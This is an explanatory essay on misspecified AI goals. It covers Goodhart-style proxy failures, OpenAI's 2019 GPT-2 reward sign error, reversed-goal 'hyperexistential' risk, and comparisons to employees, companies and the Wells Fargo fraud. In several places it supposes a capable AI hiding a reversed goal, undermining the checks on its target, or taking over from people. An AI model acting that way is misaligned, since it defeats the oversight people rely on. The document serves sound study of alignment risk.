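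The number of settings doubles with each switch. With 20 switches there are 1,048,576 settings, so a goal that misjudges only one of them is wrong in less than one in a million cases. An ordinary test based on random samples would almost certainly miss that error.

But people don't have to sample at random. Railway engineers know which settings cause crashes, so they would check those first, and an interlocking system prevents conflicting routes from being set. Once crashes are unreachable, it no longer matters how the proxy scores them, and the 2e bound applies to the remaining settings. The model is more worrying for systems that can reach dangerous states nobody has thought of.

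### A thin spike in a continuous world

Real situations usually vary continuously, and if a goal's score can't jump, it can't be right about every state but one. In Cross and colleagues' second model, a state is a point in a space with any number of dimensions, each running from 0 to 1. Both goals must be continuous and use the full range from 0 to 1. The proxy passes the test if, at a randomly sampled point, the chance that it differs from the true goal by more than a tolerance α is less than β.

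They prove that some catastrophic proxy always passes, however small α and β are. They start with a copy of the true goal and slightly trim its highest and lowest values, by no more than half the tolerance, so that no state scores a full 1. They then add a narrow spike that rises to exactly 1 at a state whose true value is 0. Because the proxy must use the full range, they also add an equally narrow dip to 0 somewhere else. The proxy now differs from the true goal by more than α only inside the spike and the dip, and making them narrow enough brings the chance of sampling either one below β.

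The tip of the spike is the proxy's only maximum, so a strong enough optimizer puts almost all the probability near it. Because the true goal is continuous, states near the tip are also worth almost nothing, and expected true value falls to 0.

The construction depends on the spike being as steep as necessary. If the gap between the proxy and the true goal could change by at most 10 per unit of distance, an error of 1 at one point would mean substantial errors up to almost 0.1 away in every direction. In a one-dimensional world, that covers at least about a tenth of all states, and a test that allowed errors in only 5 percent of states would reject the proxy. In a ten-dimensional world, a ball of radius 0.1 fills about 0.000000025 percent of the space, and the same test would almost certainly miss it. A limit on steepness, which helps a lot in a simple world, therefore helps very little when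 many things can vary at once.

### Existence and likelihood

Cross and colleagues say they have proved only that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one. They call the goal with the spike "not particularly natural" and expect the most natural goals that pass a strict test to suit people well.

Estimating the risk requires knowing how likely training is to produce each possible goal. Cross and colleagues consider the assumption that simpler goals are more likely, which has some support from studies of machine learning. But a goal's simplicity depends on the universal Turing machine used to measure it, which is roughly the programming language in which the goal is described. They point out that changing the machine can make the probability of a given goal as large or as small as anyone likes. An estimate would therefore need a stronger assumption about how training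 works.

*All I know is Goodhart* argues that maximizing a proxy is still the best choice in expectation if all anyone knows about its error is that each possible error is exactly as likely as its opposite, because the possible errors then cancel out on average. So someone who thinks that maximizing a particular proxy will be harmful must believe that it is more likely to overestimate than underestimate the value of the states the system would pick.

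A state can rank highly because it is excellent or because the proxy overrates it. When there are many states and the proxy is noisy, overrated states will be overrepresented at the top of the ranking. The top state is therefore likely to be worse than the proxy predicts, but this doesn't make catastrophe likely, because a slightly overrated state may still be very good. A catastrophe requires some of the errors to be large compared with the real differences between good states.

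Experiments provide some evidence that harmful errors occur. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* found that, across a wide range of environments and reward functions, optimizing an imperfect proxy beyond a certain point often reduced performance on the true goal. Because this happened often, it is stronger evidence than one artificial spike. But a fall in performance is much less than a catastrophe, and whether training language models finds such errors is a separate empirical question.

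### Wrong weights

A goal can also include everything people value but weight some of it wrongly. Neth suggested studying proxies of this kind, and Cross and colleagues do so in their third model. There, the value of a state depends on a list of attributes, and the proxy must increase whenever any of these attributes increases. The proxy can differ from the true goal only in how much of one attribute makes up for a loss of another.

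A system with such a goal will end up on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states in which nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another. But Cross and colleagues prove that, when the attributes are bounded, some proxy of this kind leads to the worst state on the frontier. In their example, an AI system runs a restaurant, and its proxy increases with both the number of meals served and how satisfied the customers are. The proxy can still be highest when the restaurant serves as many meals as possible and nobody enjoys them.

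However, the theorem allows the weights to be wrong by any amount. A goal that gives customer satisfaction a millionth of its proper weight still counts as covering satisfaction, but it is far more than slightly wrong. For a smaller error, suppose the weights on two goods are swapped, so that the true value is 2a + b and the proxy is a + 2b. The loss then depends on which combinations of a and b are possible.

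Suppose a² + b² can be at most 1, with neither good below zero, so the possible states form a quarter of a disc. The best state has about 0.89 of a and 0.45 of b, and its true value is 2.24. The system chooses 0.45 of a and 0.89 of b, which is worth 1.79, or 80 percent of the best. If instead a + b can be at most 1, the possible states form a triangle. The best state is all a, worth 2, and the system chooses all b, worth 1, or 50 percent of the best. Along the disc's curved edge, each further increase in one good requires giving up more of the other, so the system stops before it gives up the other entirely.

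The same calculation works for other pairs of weights:

| Weights in the true goal (swapped in the proxy) | Share kept on the quarter disc | Share kept on the triangle |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 and 1 | 99.995% | 99% |
| 2 and 1 | 80% | 50% |
| 10 and 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 100 and 1 | 2% | 1% |

With weights of 1.01 and 1 on the triangle, the system produces only b, although producing only a would serve people best. This loses only about 1 percent of the value. A tiny error can flip the allocation only because the options are almost equally good. So people can't judge the harm from a wrong goal by how different the resulting world looks.

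Small errors in the weights cause only small losses when total value is a weighted sum and no amount can be negative. If every weight is within 10 percent of the correct one, each state's proxy score is between 0.9 and 1.1 times its true value. The state with the highest proxy score therefore has at least 0.9 ÷ 1.1, or about 82 percent, of the best achievable value. If the weights are within 1 percent, it has at least 98 percent. This holds for any number of goods and any set of possible states, so it gives Grace's optimism a mathematical basis if trained systems make only errors like these.

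The guarantee fails if amounts can be negative. Suppose the weights are again 1.01 and 1, and people start with half a unit of each good, for a true value of 1.005. The system can exchange a for b one for one, so the two always add up to 1. If a can't fall below 0, the true value ends at 1, which is almost no loss. If a can fall to −100, the true value ends at 0, and if a can fall to −1,000, it ends at −9. Each exchange does only a little harm, but the system keeps making them until a reaches its lower limit. The error in the total score keeps growing as it does so, even though the error in the weights stays at about 1 percent.

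The guarantee also fails when people need some of each good but the proxy treats the goods as interchangeable. Suppose food (a) and water (b) share one unit of resources, and the true value is 4ab. An even split gives the best possible value, 1. The proxy is 2a + 2.01b − 1.

| Resources for food and water | True value | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1.00 | 1.005 |
| 40% and 60% | 0.96 | 1.006 |
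| 20% and 80% | 0.64 | 1.008 |
| 0% and 100% | 0.00 | 1.010 |

For any split between 60:40 and 40:60, the proxy is off by less than 0.05, so people used to such splits might consider it an excellent description of their values. The system still chooses all water and no food, even though the goal includes food. Including everything people value in a goal therefore isn't enough to protect each part of it.

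### What "small" must mean

The optimists' conclusion follows from the 2e bound only if the error is small, compared with what is at stake, in every state the system can reach. The conclusion also holds if the proxy never overrates a reachable state by much and never underrates the best one by much. Nearly correct weights meet this standard if total value really is a weighted sum and nothing can fall far below zero. A good record in familiar situations isn't enough, because a goal can have such a record and still be badly wrong elsewhere.

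The pessimists' conclusion requires a proxy whose error is small only on average or only in the cases people have checked. Some reachable state must also be terrible yet score higher on the proxy than every good state, and the system must be strong enough to find it. Cross and colleagues show that such goals can pass very strict tests. To claim that disaster is probable, pessimists must also show that training tends to produce such goals.

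Both descriptions can be true of the same goal, depending on how strongly a system optimizes it. A weak system may be able to reach only states close to today's, where the goal is accurate, so people can safely let it maximize the goal. A stronger system with the same goal can reach states that nobody has checked. Tests on the weaker system would measure the goal's errors correctly, but only for the states that system could reach.

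## The 2019 training run with a flipped sign

In 2019, researchers at OpenAI accidentally trained a language model to write the text that people would rate worst, because a change to their code had reversed the sign of the reward. The code for the faulty goal was nearly identical to the code for the intended one, but it rewarded the opposite behaviour.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes the error near its end. The researchers were training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue book excerpts in a positive and happy style. Human raters picked the happiest of four continuations of each excerpt, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict those choices. They then trained GPT-2 to write continuations that the reward model scored highly. When the code was correct, raters preferred the trained model's text to the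 original model's 88 percent of the time.

The researchers had also told raters to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative, even if its mood was cheerful, so the reward model gave such text very low scores. The flipped sign turned the lowest scores into the highest, and GPT-2 quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the excerpt was innocent.

### Why the text stayed fluent

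A language model trained only to raise a reward model's score can drift into nonsense that happens to score well. When Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 for positive sentiment without a safeguard, it produced strings like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". They normally prevented this by subtracting a penalty:

training score = reward − β × drift

Drift measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely the trained model is than the original GPT-2 to write a given text. Its average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models. β sets the weight of the penalty on drift. Raters judged only style, so the researchers relied on this penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

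A bug that reversed the whole training score would turn the penalty into a bonus for abandoning ordinary English. But OpenAI's bug also reversed the penalty itself, so the penalty apparently changed sign twice and ended up as it began:

| What the bug reverses | Training score | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | reward − β × drift | Fluent, happy text |
| The whole score | −reward + β × drift | Gibberish |
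| The whole score and the penalty | −reward − β × drift | Fluent text that raters would score worst |

OpenAI has not published the faulty code, but this reconstruction explains how the bug could flip the penalty and still leave the text fluent. *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, a video script posted by Writer, gives the same explanation and suggests someone may have deleted a single minus sign from code that both calculations used.

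Ziegler and colleagues' formula for the best possible model under such a penalty is the same exponential reweighting that the Boltzmann optimizer uses, with the original model as the starting point and 1 ÷ β as the optimizing power. Suppose β is 0.5 and an excerpt has only four possible continuations:

| Continuation | Reward | Original model | Correct sign | Reversed sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
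| Cheerful | +1 | 30% | 76% | 1% |
| Neutral | 0 | 69% | 24% | 14% |
| Sexually explicit | −3 | 1% | under 0.001% | 85% |
| Gibberish | −3 | 1 in a trillion | almost 0 | 1 in 12 billion |

Explicit text and gibberish have the same reward, but the original model sometimes wrote explicit text and almost never wrote gibberish. The penalty preserves that difference, so training with the reversed sign favours bad text in fluent English.

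A single sign error in the reward model's training could have the same effect. The paper's printed formula for the reward model's loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, lacks a minus sign. A reward model trained on the formula as printed would learn to score the raters' favourites below the alternatives, while the drift penalty would keep the text fluent. The successful runs show that OpenAI's working code didn't contain this mistake.

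### What limited the damage

The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after training had finished. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) suggests a remedy modelled on Toyota's Andon cord, which workers pull to stop an assembly line. With such a mechanism, any rater could have stopped the training.

This remedy would help only if raters were reading the model's output during the run, as they did in some of the project's experiments. If they were, their ratings may have made things worse. Each low rating for explicit text would have helped the reward model recognize such text, and with the sign reversed, the language model would have been rewarded more accurately for writing it.

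In those experiments, the researchers also regularly asked raters to compare the trained model's text with the original GPT-2's. A model with a reversed reward would have lost nearly all of these comparisons, so an automatic rule that paused training whenever the model lost by a wide margin could have caught the error overnight.

The only damage OpenAI describes is a spoiled training run, and it gives no figure for what the mistake cost. The goal was as wrong as it could be, but the harm was small because the model had so little power. It could only write passages of about a sentence, which people were free to discard.

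### Small changes in a description

*Formalizing the fragility of values*, a short research proposal, points out that adding a minus sign to a description of human values is essentially a one-bit change but leads to the worst outcome an optimizer can produce. It also says that small changes usually have small effects. For example, if value declines smoothly from a single best point, a slight error in the description may move that point only slightly.

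Suppose a heating system can keep a room anywhere between 5 and 40 degrees and maximizes the score −(temperature − 20)². Changing the 20 to 21 makes the room one degree too warm. Deleting the minus sign makes the system heat the room to 40 degrees, as far from 20 as it can get. Changing the 20 to 90 also makes it heat the room to 40. Each edit changes one character, so the number of changed characters is a poor guide to the harm, which depends on how the edit changes the ranking of the temperatures the system can reach.

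The OpenAI project also produced a more ordinary wrong goal. The researchers trained GPT-2 to summarize news articles and Reddit posts, and raters tended to prefer summaries that copied whole sentences, perhaps because these were quick to check. The trained model copied whole sentences 98 percent of the time for news and 71 percent of the time for Reddit. Raters usually preferred its summaries to human-written ones, but the researchers thought the human summaries conveyed the overall message better.

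This error, a bias that ran through tens of thousands of human judgments, did little harm. It made the summaries less original, but the researchers judged 55 of 60 summaries by the trained model to be accurate, compared with 12 of 60 by the original GPT-2. The sign error may have been one character long, yet it made a model useless for its purpose.

These results fit the 2e bound. Reversing a goal makes the proxy's largest error about as large as it can be, so the bound does not rule out even the worst outcome.

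### When a near miss is worse than a wide miss

Brian Tomasik, an essayist who writes about reducing suffering, argues that an AI goal that narrowly misses human values can be worse than one unrelated to them. His standard example of an unrelated goal is that of the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI system that tries to fill the universe with paperclips. It might well kill everyone, but its goal gives it no direct reason to create beings that suffer. A system that represents what people care about could be more dangerous, because a small error might lead it to create such beings in enormous numbers.

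Tomasik's extreme case is a powerful system with a perfect description of human values and a reversed sign. It would fill every galaxy it could reach with torment. The more accurate the description, the worse the outcome would be, because the system would have a more precise account of what people most want to avoid.

Tomasik also describes a near miss with the correct sign. People ask a system to create as many happy minds as possible, but its definition of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so the minds it creates have severe depression or other mental illnesses. He expects much less suffering per mind than in the first case, because the system isn't optimizing for suffering. But a paperclip maximizer would have no reason to create these minds.

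Ordinary human errors can follow the same pattern. In 2016, hackers sent the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign an email disguised as a security warning from Google. A campaign aide replied that the email was "legitimate", and the hackers got into the account. The aide later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". Tomasik notes that either a correct reply or complete gibberish would have been harmless.

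Tomasik infers that research on giving AI systems human values could at first increase the risk of a near miss. The risk is close to zero if nobody attempts this research and zero if it succeeds perfectly, so it must peak somewhere in between. But he doesn't claim that near misses cause more suffering overall than other goals. A paperclip maximizer might simulate creatures in agony because the results were useful to it, while a near-miss AI might retain enough human values to avoid causing the worst agony.

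How much a small chance of reversal should worry people depends on how they weigh the worst outcomes against the best. Suppose an unrelated goal leads to an outcome worth 0, a correct goal to one worth G, and a reversed goal to one worth −B. If these are the only possible outcomes, trying to give a system human values is worse than giving it an unrelated goal only if the chance of reversal times B exceeds the chance of success times G. If the best future is as good as the worst is bad, trying is worse only when reversal is more likely than success.

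The trade-off is very different for someone who cares only about preventing suffering. Tomasik supposes that the future will by default contain a millionth of the maximum possible suffering. A correct goal could prevent at most that millionth, while a reversed one would create nearly all the suffering possible. A chance of reversal above about one in a million would then outweigh the benefit. He calls this calculation simplistic, and the millionth is only an illustration.

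### How likely a reversal is

OpenAI's account of the bug prompted an online discussion, *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, about whether a similar mistake could lead to a fate worse than extinction. One participant had often trained systems on a reversed objective by accident and said they usually learned nothing. This participant estimated a chance of less than one in a million that a new system trained from scratch this way would kill everyone before anyone noticed. Another settled on a chance of roughly 1 in 30,000 for a catastrophe caused by a reversed sign.

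These estimates measure slightly different things, and both rest on little data. On Tomasik's assumption, a 1 in 30,000 chance of reversal would add about 33 times as much expected suffering as a correct goal could prevent, while a one in a million chance would add roughly as much as a correct goal could prevent. His argument therefore depends on differences between tiny probabilities that nobody knows how to estimate.

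People are likely to notice a reversed goal early because it ranks every pair of unequal outcomes backwards. Comparing one clearly good outcome with one clearly bad one is enough to expose it. By contrast, the catastrophic goal that Cross and colleagues constructed was accurate almost everywhere, so a random test would probably miss its error.

The run had already finished when OpenAI noticed the problem, so it does not support one participant's argument that people would simply switch the system off. OpenAI also taught GPT-2 to write before giving it the reward, and developers have trained many later language models in the same order. The participant thought it unlikely that builders would give the goal to an already capable system, and argued that any other system would need time to learn how to deceive them.

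A more capable model could have the skills to hide a reversed goal from the start. But a reversed reward reinforces openly bad output, so a model that behaved well to avoid detection would lose reward throughout training. Someone checking the model's output would therefore probably detect the problem early.

An error introduced after testing is more worrying. Tomasik mentions a cosmic ray flipping a bit in a computer's memory. As safeguards, he suggests error-correcting memory and having several teams specify the goal independently. A participant in the same discussion doubted that a reversed reward could end up in control unless builders used no checksums, which are automatic tests for altered data. But checksums detect accidental corruption, not programmers' own mistakes. OpenAI's bug came from a deliberate rewrite of the code, so catching it would have required testing how the code behaved.

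A reversed goal can produce the worst possible outcome only if the original goal was very accurate. OpenAI called GPT-2's output "maximally bad", but it was the worst text only according to a reward model that had learned about mood and offensiveness. Reversing a crude goal might produce something closer to a paperclip maximizer. One participant concluded that the chance of the worst case was near zero, since everything except the sign would have to be nearly perfect. This somewhat underestimates the risk, because builders will be trying to make everything else nearly perfect, and the closer they get, the more damage one remaining sign error can do.

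### Other ways to reach the opposite of a goal

Other errors could have similar effects. A programmer might flip the sign of the weight on only one component of a goal, or someone might swap the labels on good and bad examples. Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples can also make it behave badly in a much wider range of situations, without any sign error.

An opponent could exploit a correct goal by making threats. Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, argues that a system with an exact description of human values also identifies the worst outcome by those values. If the system gives in to extortion, that outcome is the most effective threat against it, so an opponent has a reason to make the threat and might carry it out.

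Arbital considers adding a decoy to the goal. The goal would rank some harmless event, such as a certain code appearing on a piece of paper, as worse than anything people dread. If the goal's sign flipped, the system would fill the universe with such pieces of paper, and extortionists would threaten to produce them too. But the system might infer that the event is likely only because its goal singles it out, and so remove the decoy from any successor it builds. The decoy would also fail if the error reversed only the part of the goal that describes human values.

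Arbital's preferred solution for early powerful systems is to leave out a full description of human values, especially the distinctions among outcomes worse than death. Such a system would perform limited tasks and avoid all side effects except those its operators had approved. People labeling examples for it could mark both death and worse fates simply as "bad", so that a reversed sign wouldn't steer the system toward the worst of them.

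A commenter on the entry objects that such a system would be indifferent between death and something worse. Another doubts that a system can learn what people value without learning what they disvalue, because both are learned from the same comparisons. This difficulty is greatest for systems that need a broad understanding of people to do their work. They may have to know what suffering is to avoid causing it, and that knowledge could become dangerous if an error reversed their goal.

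## Human employees, companies and a human with unlimited power

Employers have always depended on people whose goals differ from their own. A restaurant owner wants profitable meals and loyal customers, while the cook also wants higher pay and shorter shifts. The owner can't remove these differences, yet most restaurants serve decent food. Optimists about AI see this as strong evidence that slightly wrong goals usually do limited harm.

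Employers don't even need workers with good values. Grace points out that particularly evil people mostly do nothing very objectionable, because it isn't in their interests. Because of incentives, the range of safe goals is wider than the range people would approve of, and an AI system might behave well even if its goal fell outside the range of human goals. Grace thinks this wider range probably shrinks for more capable systems but still exists.

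### Companies as a test case

Companies extend the comparison to agents more powerful than any individual. Grace takes the standard argument that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe and applies it to them:

1. Companies pursue goals, because doing so is profitable.
2. Nobody knows how to give a company exactly human goals, and a goal such as maximum revenue will conflict badly with human welfare once a company is powerful enough.
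3. Companies can do things far beyond any individual's ability, so they will take control of the future away from people.

Companies cause serious problems, but few people expect them to end the world, so Grace concludes that the argument proves too much. Its defenders might reply that companies consist of people, who can restrain them, or that companies aren't intelligent or coherent enough to take over. She answers that defenders must then add these points to the argument and show that AI systems differ from companies in these ways.

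This is a good answer to anyone who infers catastrophe from an imperfect goal alone. It is less reassuring about AI systems, which may well be different. A company that wanted to poison a city's water would need engineers and drivers to cooperate, and any of them could refuse or call the police. A company run entirely by AI systems wouldn't need their consent.

Companies also do serious harm to some groups, and their record is most encouraging for those who can push back. Customers can leave, workers can quit and neighbours can sue. The farm animals that Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss can do none of these things, and the food industry treats them far worse.

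### Why contracts with gaps usually work

Employment contracts leave out most of what employers care about. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) compares these contracts with the reward functions that engineers write for AI systems. An ideal contract would state the reward for every action in every situation. Real contracts fall short because nobody can foresee every situation, drafting takes effort, and courts can't check everything that matters. Reward functions have gaps for similar reasons.

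Their main example is a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. After the robot is trained, someone places a vase in its path. The reward function doesn't mention vases, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker whose contract pays only for boxes would walk around the vase.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attribute the difference to what they call implied terms, which society adds where the written contract leaves something out. The worker and the robot have the same written goal, but the worker also knows that if she breaks the vase she might have to pay for it, lose her job or get a bad reputation, and she would probably feel ashamed too. If the detour costs her $2 in pay, she will take it as long as she expects breaking the vase to be worse for her than losing the $2.

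These implied terms vary with the circumstances. If the boxes contain medical equipment that patients urgently need, most people would want her to hurry and not worry about the vase, unless perhaps the vase is sacred to those patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think it is impossible to write all such norms into a machine. They want researchers to build systems that predict how a community would judge an action and count expected disapproval against it.

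Their account supports the optimists' claim that people work well under badly incomplete instructions. But it also means that the success of human employment is weak evidence about how a machine with only the instructions would behave.

### When a stronger incentive does more harm

Even human workers neglect what their contracts omit if the reward for something else is large enough. In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled this problem with a worker who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. According to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's summary, the employer may do better by offering less than the strongest available incentive for the measurable task, because a strong incentive draws effort away from the rest.

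As a simplified example, suppose a bank clerk has two tasks, selling products and finding out what customers need, and the bank can measure only sales. Without a bonus, the clerk puts 4 units of effort into each task. Each increase in the sales bonus adds 2 units of effort to selling and removes 1 from finding out what customers need, because a busier clerk has less attention to spare.

| Sales bonus | Effort on selling | Effort on customers' needs | Value if the two add | Value if the two multiply |
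|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Small | 6 | 3 | 9 | 18 |
| Medium | 8 | 2 | 10 | 16 |
| Large | 10 | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| Very large | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

If value is the sum of the two kinds of effort, the largest bonus is best, ignoring its cost. Multiplying them is more realistic, since a product that nobody needs is worth little however hard the clerk sells it. Then a small bonus helps and a very large one destroys all the value. Sales and total effort rise in every row, so a manager who looked only at those figures would keep raising the bonus.

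Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's optimizer always drives an omitted attribute to its minimum. The clerk does so only under the largest bonus, because he has other reasons to look after customers and the smaller bonuses don't outweigh them. In this model the employer can set the optimization strength by choosing the size of the bonus.

### The Wells Fargo sales targets

In 1998, the American bank Wells Fargo began to put more emphasis on cross-selling, which means selling additional products to existing customers. It kept a strong incentive for this in place for years. Its stated aim was to sell customers products they wanted, needed and would use. To show its success, it published the average number of products per household, which did not measure whether anyone needed or used them.

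The bank's leaders raised the sales plans nearly every year through 2013. By about 2010, people in various parts of the bank thought the plans were far too high to meet by selling products that customers wanted. Many employees feared losing their jobs if they missed their targets. Thousands of them broke the law or sold customers products of little or no value. Some forged signatures to open accounts, then moved customers' money into them so that the accounts would count as sales. The bank later admitted all of this in the Department of Justice's 2020 *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*.

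The published number became steadily less informative. In 2013 it grew by 0.11 products per household, which the bank presented as a record. Of this growth, 0.04 came from a type of account that the bank hadn't counted before, and the rest from products that nobody had used for at least a year. The unauthorized accounts also raised the baseline for future targets, so cheating in one year made it harder to meet the next year's target honestly.

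The bank estimated that employees had opened about 1.5 million deposit accounts and applied for 565,000 credit cards that customers may not have authorized (Fortune, 2016). Some customers paid overdraft fees because their money was no longer in their original accounts. According to the agreement, the bank collected millions of dollars in fees and interest it was not entitled to and damaged some customers' credit ratings. It dismissed over 5,300 employees between 2011 and 2016, almost all from branches.

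Warnings from inside the bank didn't stop the practice. The bank fired a group of employees in Colorado for it in 2002, and in 2004 an internal investigator called the practice a "growing plague". By 2012, regional executives regularly objected to the sales plans, but the head of the division refused to make fundamental changes. In 2015 the bank's main regulator received information that played down the problem.

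Outside authorities seem to have been decisive. In September 2016 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, fined Wells Fargo $100 million, part of a $185 million total that its director, Richard Cordray, announced in his *Prepared Remarks*. The bank's market value fell by about $7.8 billion after the news, and it abolished its product sales goals that year. In 2020 it agreed to pay another $3 billion, of which $500 million was for investors, according to the Department of Justice's press release *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion*.

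Optimists can point out that the harm was limited. Most of the bank's services continued as usual, and the penalties were far larger than the improper fees. Employees largely missed their targets, even after the bank began lowering the targets partway through the year. Anyone willing to invent unlimited accounts could have met almost any target, so most employees probably refused to cheat or cheated only a little.

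Pessimists can point out that the practice lasted about 14 years, even though the people involved were ordinary clerks and managers. Some changed customers' phone numbers or email addresses so that the bank's satisfaction surveys wouldn't reach those customers. If ordinary employees could weaken the bank's checks, a more capable system with a similar incentive could probably do much more. A single notorious scandal doesn't show how often sales targets lead to fraud, but it does show that people given a reasonable-sounding target may undermine the means of checking it.

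### Which limits would hold for a far more capable AI

At Wells Fargo, the damage stayed limited largely because of things outside the sales target. One was that the clerks had little power. They could open accounts, but they couldn't take over the country. Grace argues that people's power comes mostly from the society around them and much less from their own intelligence. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. An AI system somewhat more intelligent than any human would likewise be much weaker than society as a whole, especially if people didn't let it own property or hold office.

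This limit depends on how much work AI systems can do in total. Grace thinks systems with the combined ability of a million present-day civilizations could probably take over. Software is easy to copy, so the limit could weaken quickly once developers have enough computers to run many copies of a capable system.

The law deters people who expect to lose more from punishment than they gain from the crime. If a fraud would bring in $1 million and the authorities catch one such fraud in ten, the penalty would have to exceed $10 million to deter it. If a more skilful offender could reduce the risk to one in a thousand, the penalty would have to exceed $1 billion. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add that it seems difficult to apply penalties such as fines or a bad reputation to an AI system. Courts can still punish the system's owners, which gives them a reason to restrain it, but this helps only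 while the owners are able to restrain it.

People also obey norms when nobody is watching, because they feel guilt and shame. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think builders could give AI systems something similar by making them treat predicted disapproval as a loss. Such a system would have two imperfect safeguards, its goal and its model of people's norms, and would do harm only if both missed the same harmful action. If each independently missed 1 percent of harmful actions, both would miss only 1 in 10,000. But a strong optimizer looks for the action with the highest combined score, which may be one of the few harmful actions that both miss.

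Competition restrains companies because customers can go elsewhere. AI systems with different goals might also restrain one another, but this would help people only if they had something to offer the systems or if some of the systems cared about them. Two timber companies competing for the same forest don't protect the trees. Copies of a single AI system would provide even less protection, since they would all share the same error in their goals.

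People put only limited effort into their goals, a limit that is easy to overlook. Clerks go home in the evening, and few people plan a hundred years ahead. Grace says she wants romance but spends very little time trying to take over the universe to get it, because that would be extremely difficult and take vast resources. She also notes that employers often prefer workers who predictably follow rules to workers who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways. This preference gives AI builders another commercial reason to make systems with modest ambitions. Builders control this limit more directly than the others, but an AI system wouldn't have it merely because people do.

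The comparison with employees is therefore good evidence about AI systems with roughly human abilities and ordinary supervision. It is less informative about more capable systems, because greater capability weakens most of the limits that made slightly wrong goals tolerable in humans.

### Removing the limits from a human

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks in his essay *An even deeper atheism* whether human values would be safe in a person without these limits. He begins with the usual reason for believing in value fragility, which is that goals that agree about familiar options can disagree when a very strong optimizer searches far beyond them. The outcome it picks may then be no better by the true goal than a randomly chosen arrangement of matter.

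This reasoning applies to any two agents with slightly different values, including two people. If it is correct, most people, given the power to optimize the whole universe, would ruin the future by one another's standards. Carlsmith asks whether people are "paperclippers" relative to each other.

He gives several examples of differences that could matter. Some of his friends would be happy with the endlessly repeated experience that Yudkowsky considers almost worthless. People who agree that only pleasure matters might still disagree slightly about which kind is best, and each would fill the universe with a different kind. Many people also care most about themselves and their families, so two equally selfish people would want very different futures.

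Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines. The lines share a track through the middle of the map, so it doesn't matter which train you take for a short journey. If you stay on to the end, different lines may take you to opposite sides of the region.

For example, classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. Both would support most hospitals and a new treatment for chronic pain. Suppose one possible future contains a million units of happiness and a hundred of suffering, and another is an empty universe. The classical utilitarian values the first future at 999,900, the negative utilitarian values it at −100, and both value the empty universe at 0, so each would choose the future that the other considers worse.

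By the same reasoning, people should fear giving unlimited power even to the person they will be next year, because their values might change slightly after they read a book or fall in love. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, and he thinks many humans would create a future far better than one full of paperclips. But he argues that anyone who uses value fragility to show that AI is dangerous must explain why it doesn't also apply to people.

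A natural answer is that people would agree after enough reflection, because they have similar brains and upbringings. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient empirical claim that nobody has yet defended. People are surely more similar to one another than to an AI system, but the argument for fragility includes no threshold for how much similarity would be enough.

### Overstated fragility or dangerous power

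One possible conclusion is that people have overstated value fragility. If you think the future would still be fairly good with a typical stranger in charge, you must believe that some differences in values are harmless even under extreme optimization. Carlsmith suggests that this could help show which differences in an AI system's values would be harmless too. But an AI system's values might differ from yours in ways that no human's do, so the comparison wouldn't settle which differences are harmless.

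People's confidence in a typical stranger is also hard to test, because the strangers they find tolerable live under the usual limits. Nobody has ever had the kind of power that Carlsmith describes. Even the worst dictators depended on soldiers and officials who could turn against them, and all of them eventually died or lost power.

Alternatively, the main danger may be concentrated power, whoever holds it. Carlsmith observes that people have always lived together without identical values. They rely partly on shared norms and partly on checks and balances, so they don't have to find out what their neighbours would do with absolute power. On this view, AI alignment is partly a problem of the balance of power.

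A comment on Carlsmith's essay supports this view with the example of population growth. Each new person has slightly different values and reduces everyone else's share of power. If that alone were harmful, people should selfishly prefer a world of 800 million to one of 8 billion. The commenter doubts that they should, and thinks adding many AI systems of roughly human ability may not be harmful either. But the commenter accepts that the outcome could be very bad if those systems were warlike or formed a coalition against humans.

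Carlsmith warns that a balance of power among AI systems might not help people. Systems with the goal of making staples could reach a fair agreement with systems with the goal of making thumbtacks and leave humans out of it. People would be safe only if they kept enough power to protect themselves, or if agents who care about them kept enough power to protect them.

These two conclusions are compatible, but the one about power requires fewer assumptions. It holds even if small differences in values are not usually fatal, as long as some are and nobody can reliably tell in advance which ones.

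### What a decent ruler could still miss

A decent human with unlimited power might create what Moorhouse and MacAskill call a common-sense utopia, in which a hundred billion happy people live in freedom without war, nature recovers, and animals suffer very little. This would be much better than today's world, but Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that it might still fall far short of the best achievable future.

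They list many ways in which such a society could go wrong without its members noticing. It might own conscious digital beings as if they were ordinary software, or it might give them full voting rights and let them outvote everyone else as their numbers grow. It might fill the world with blissful minds that have no friendships or knowledge. If conscious experience is all that matters, it might instead waste resources on friendships and knowledge that could have supported more bliss. Often no choice is acceptable on every reasonable moral view.

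The largest potential loss comes from scale. If value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well, a perfect civilization confined to our galaxy would achieve only one 20-billionth of the possible value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. A common-sense utopia confined to our solar system would achieve even less.

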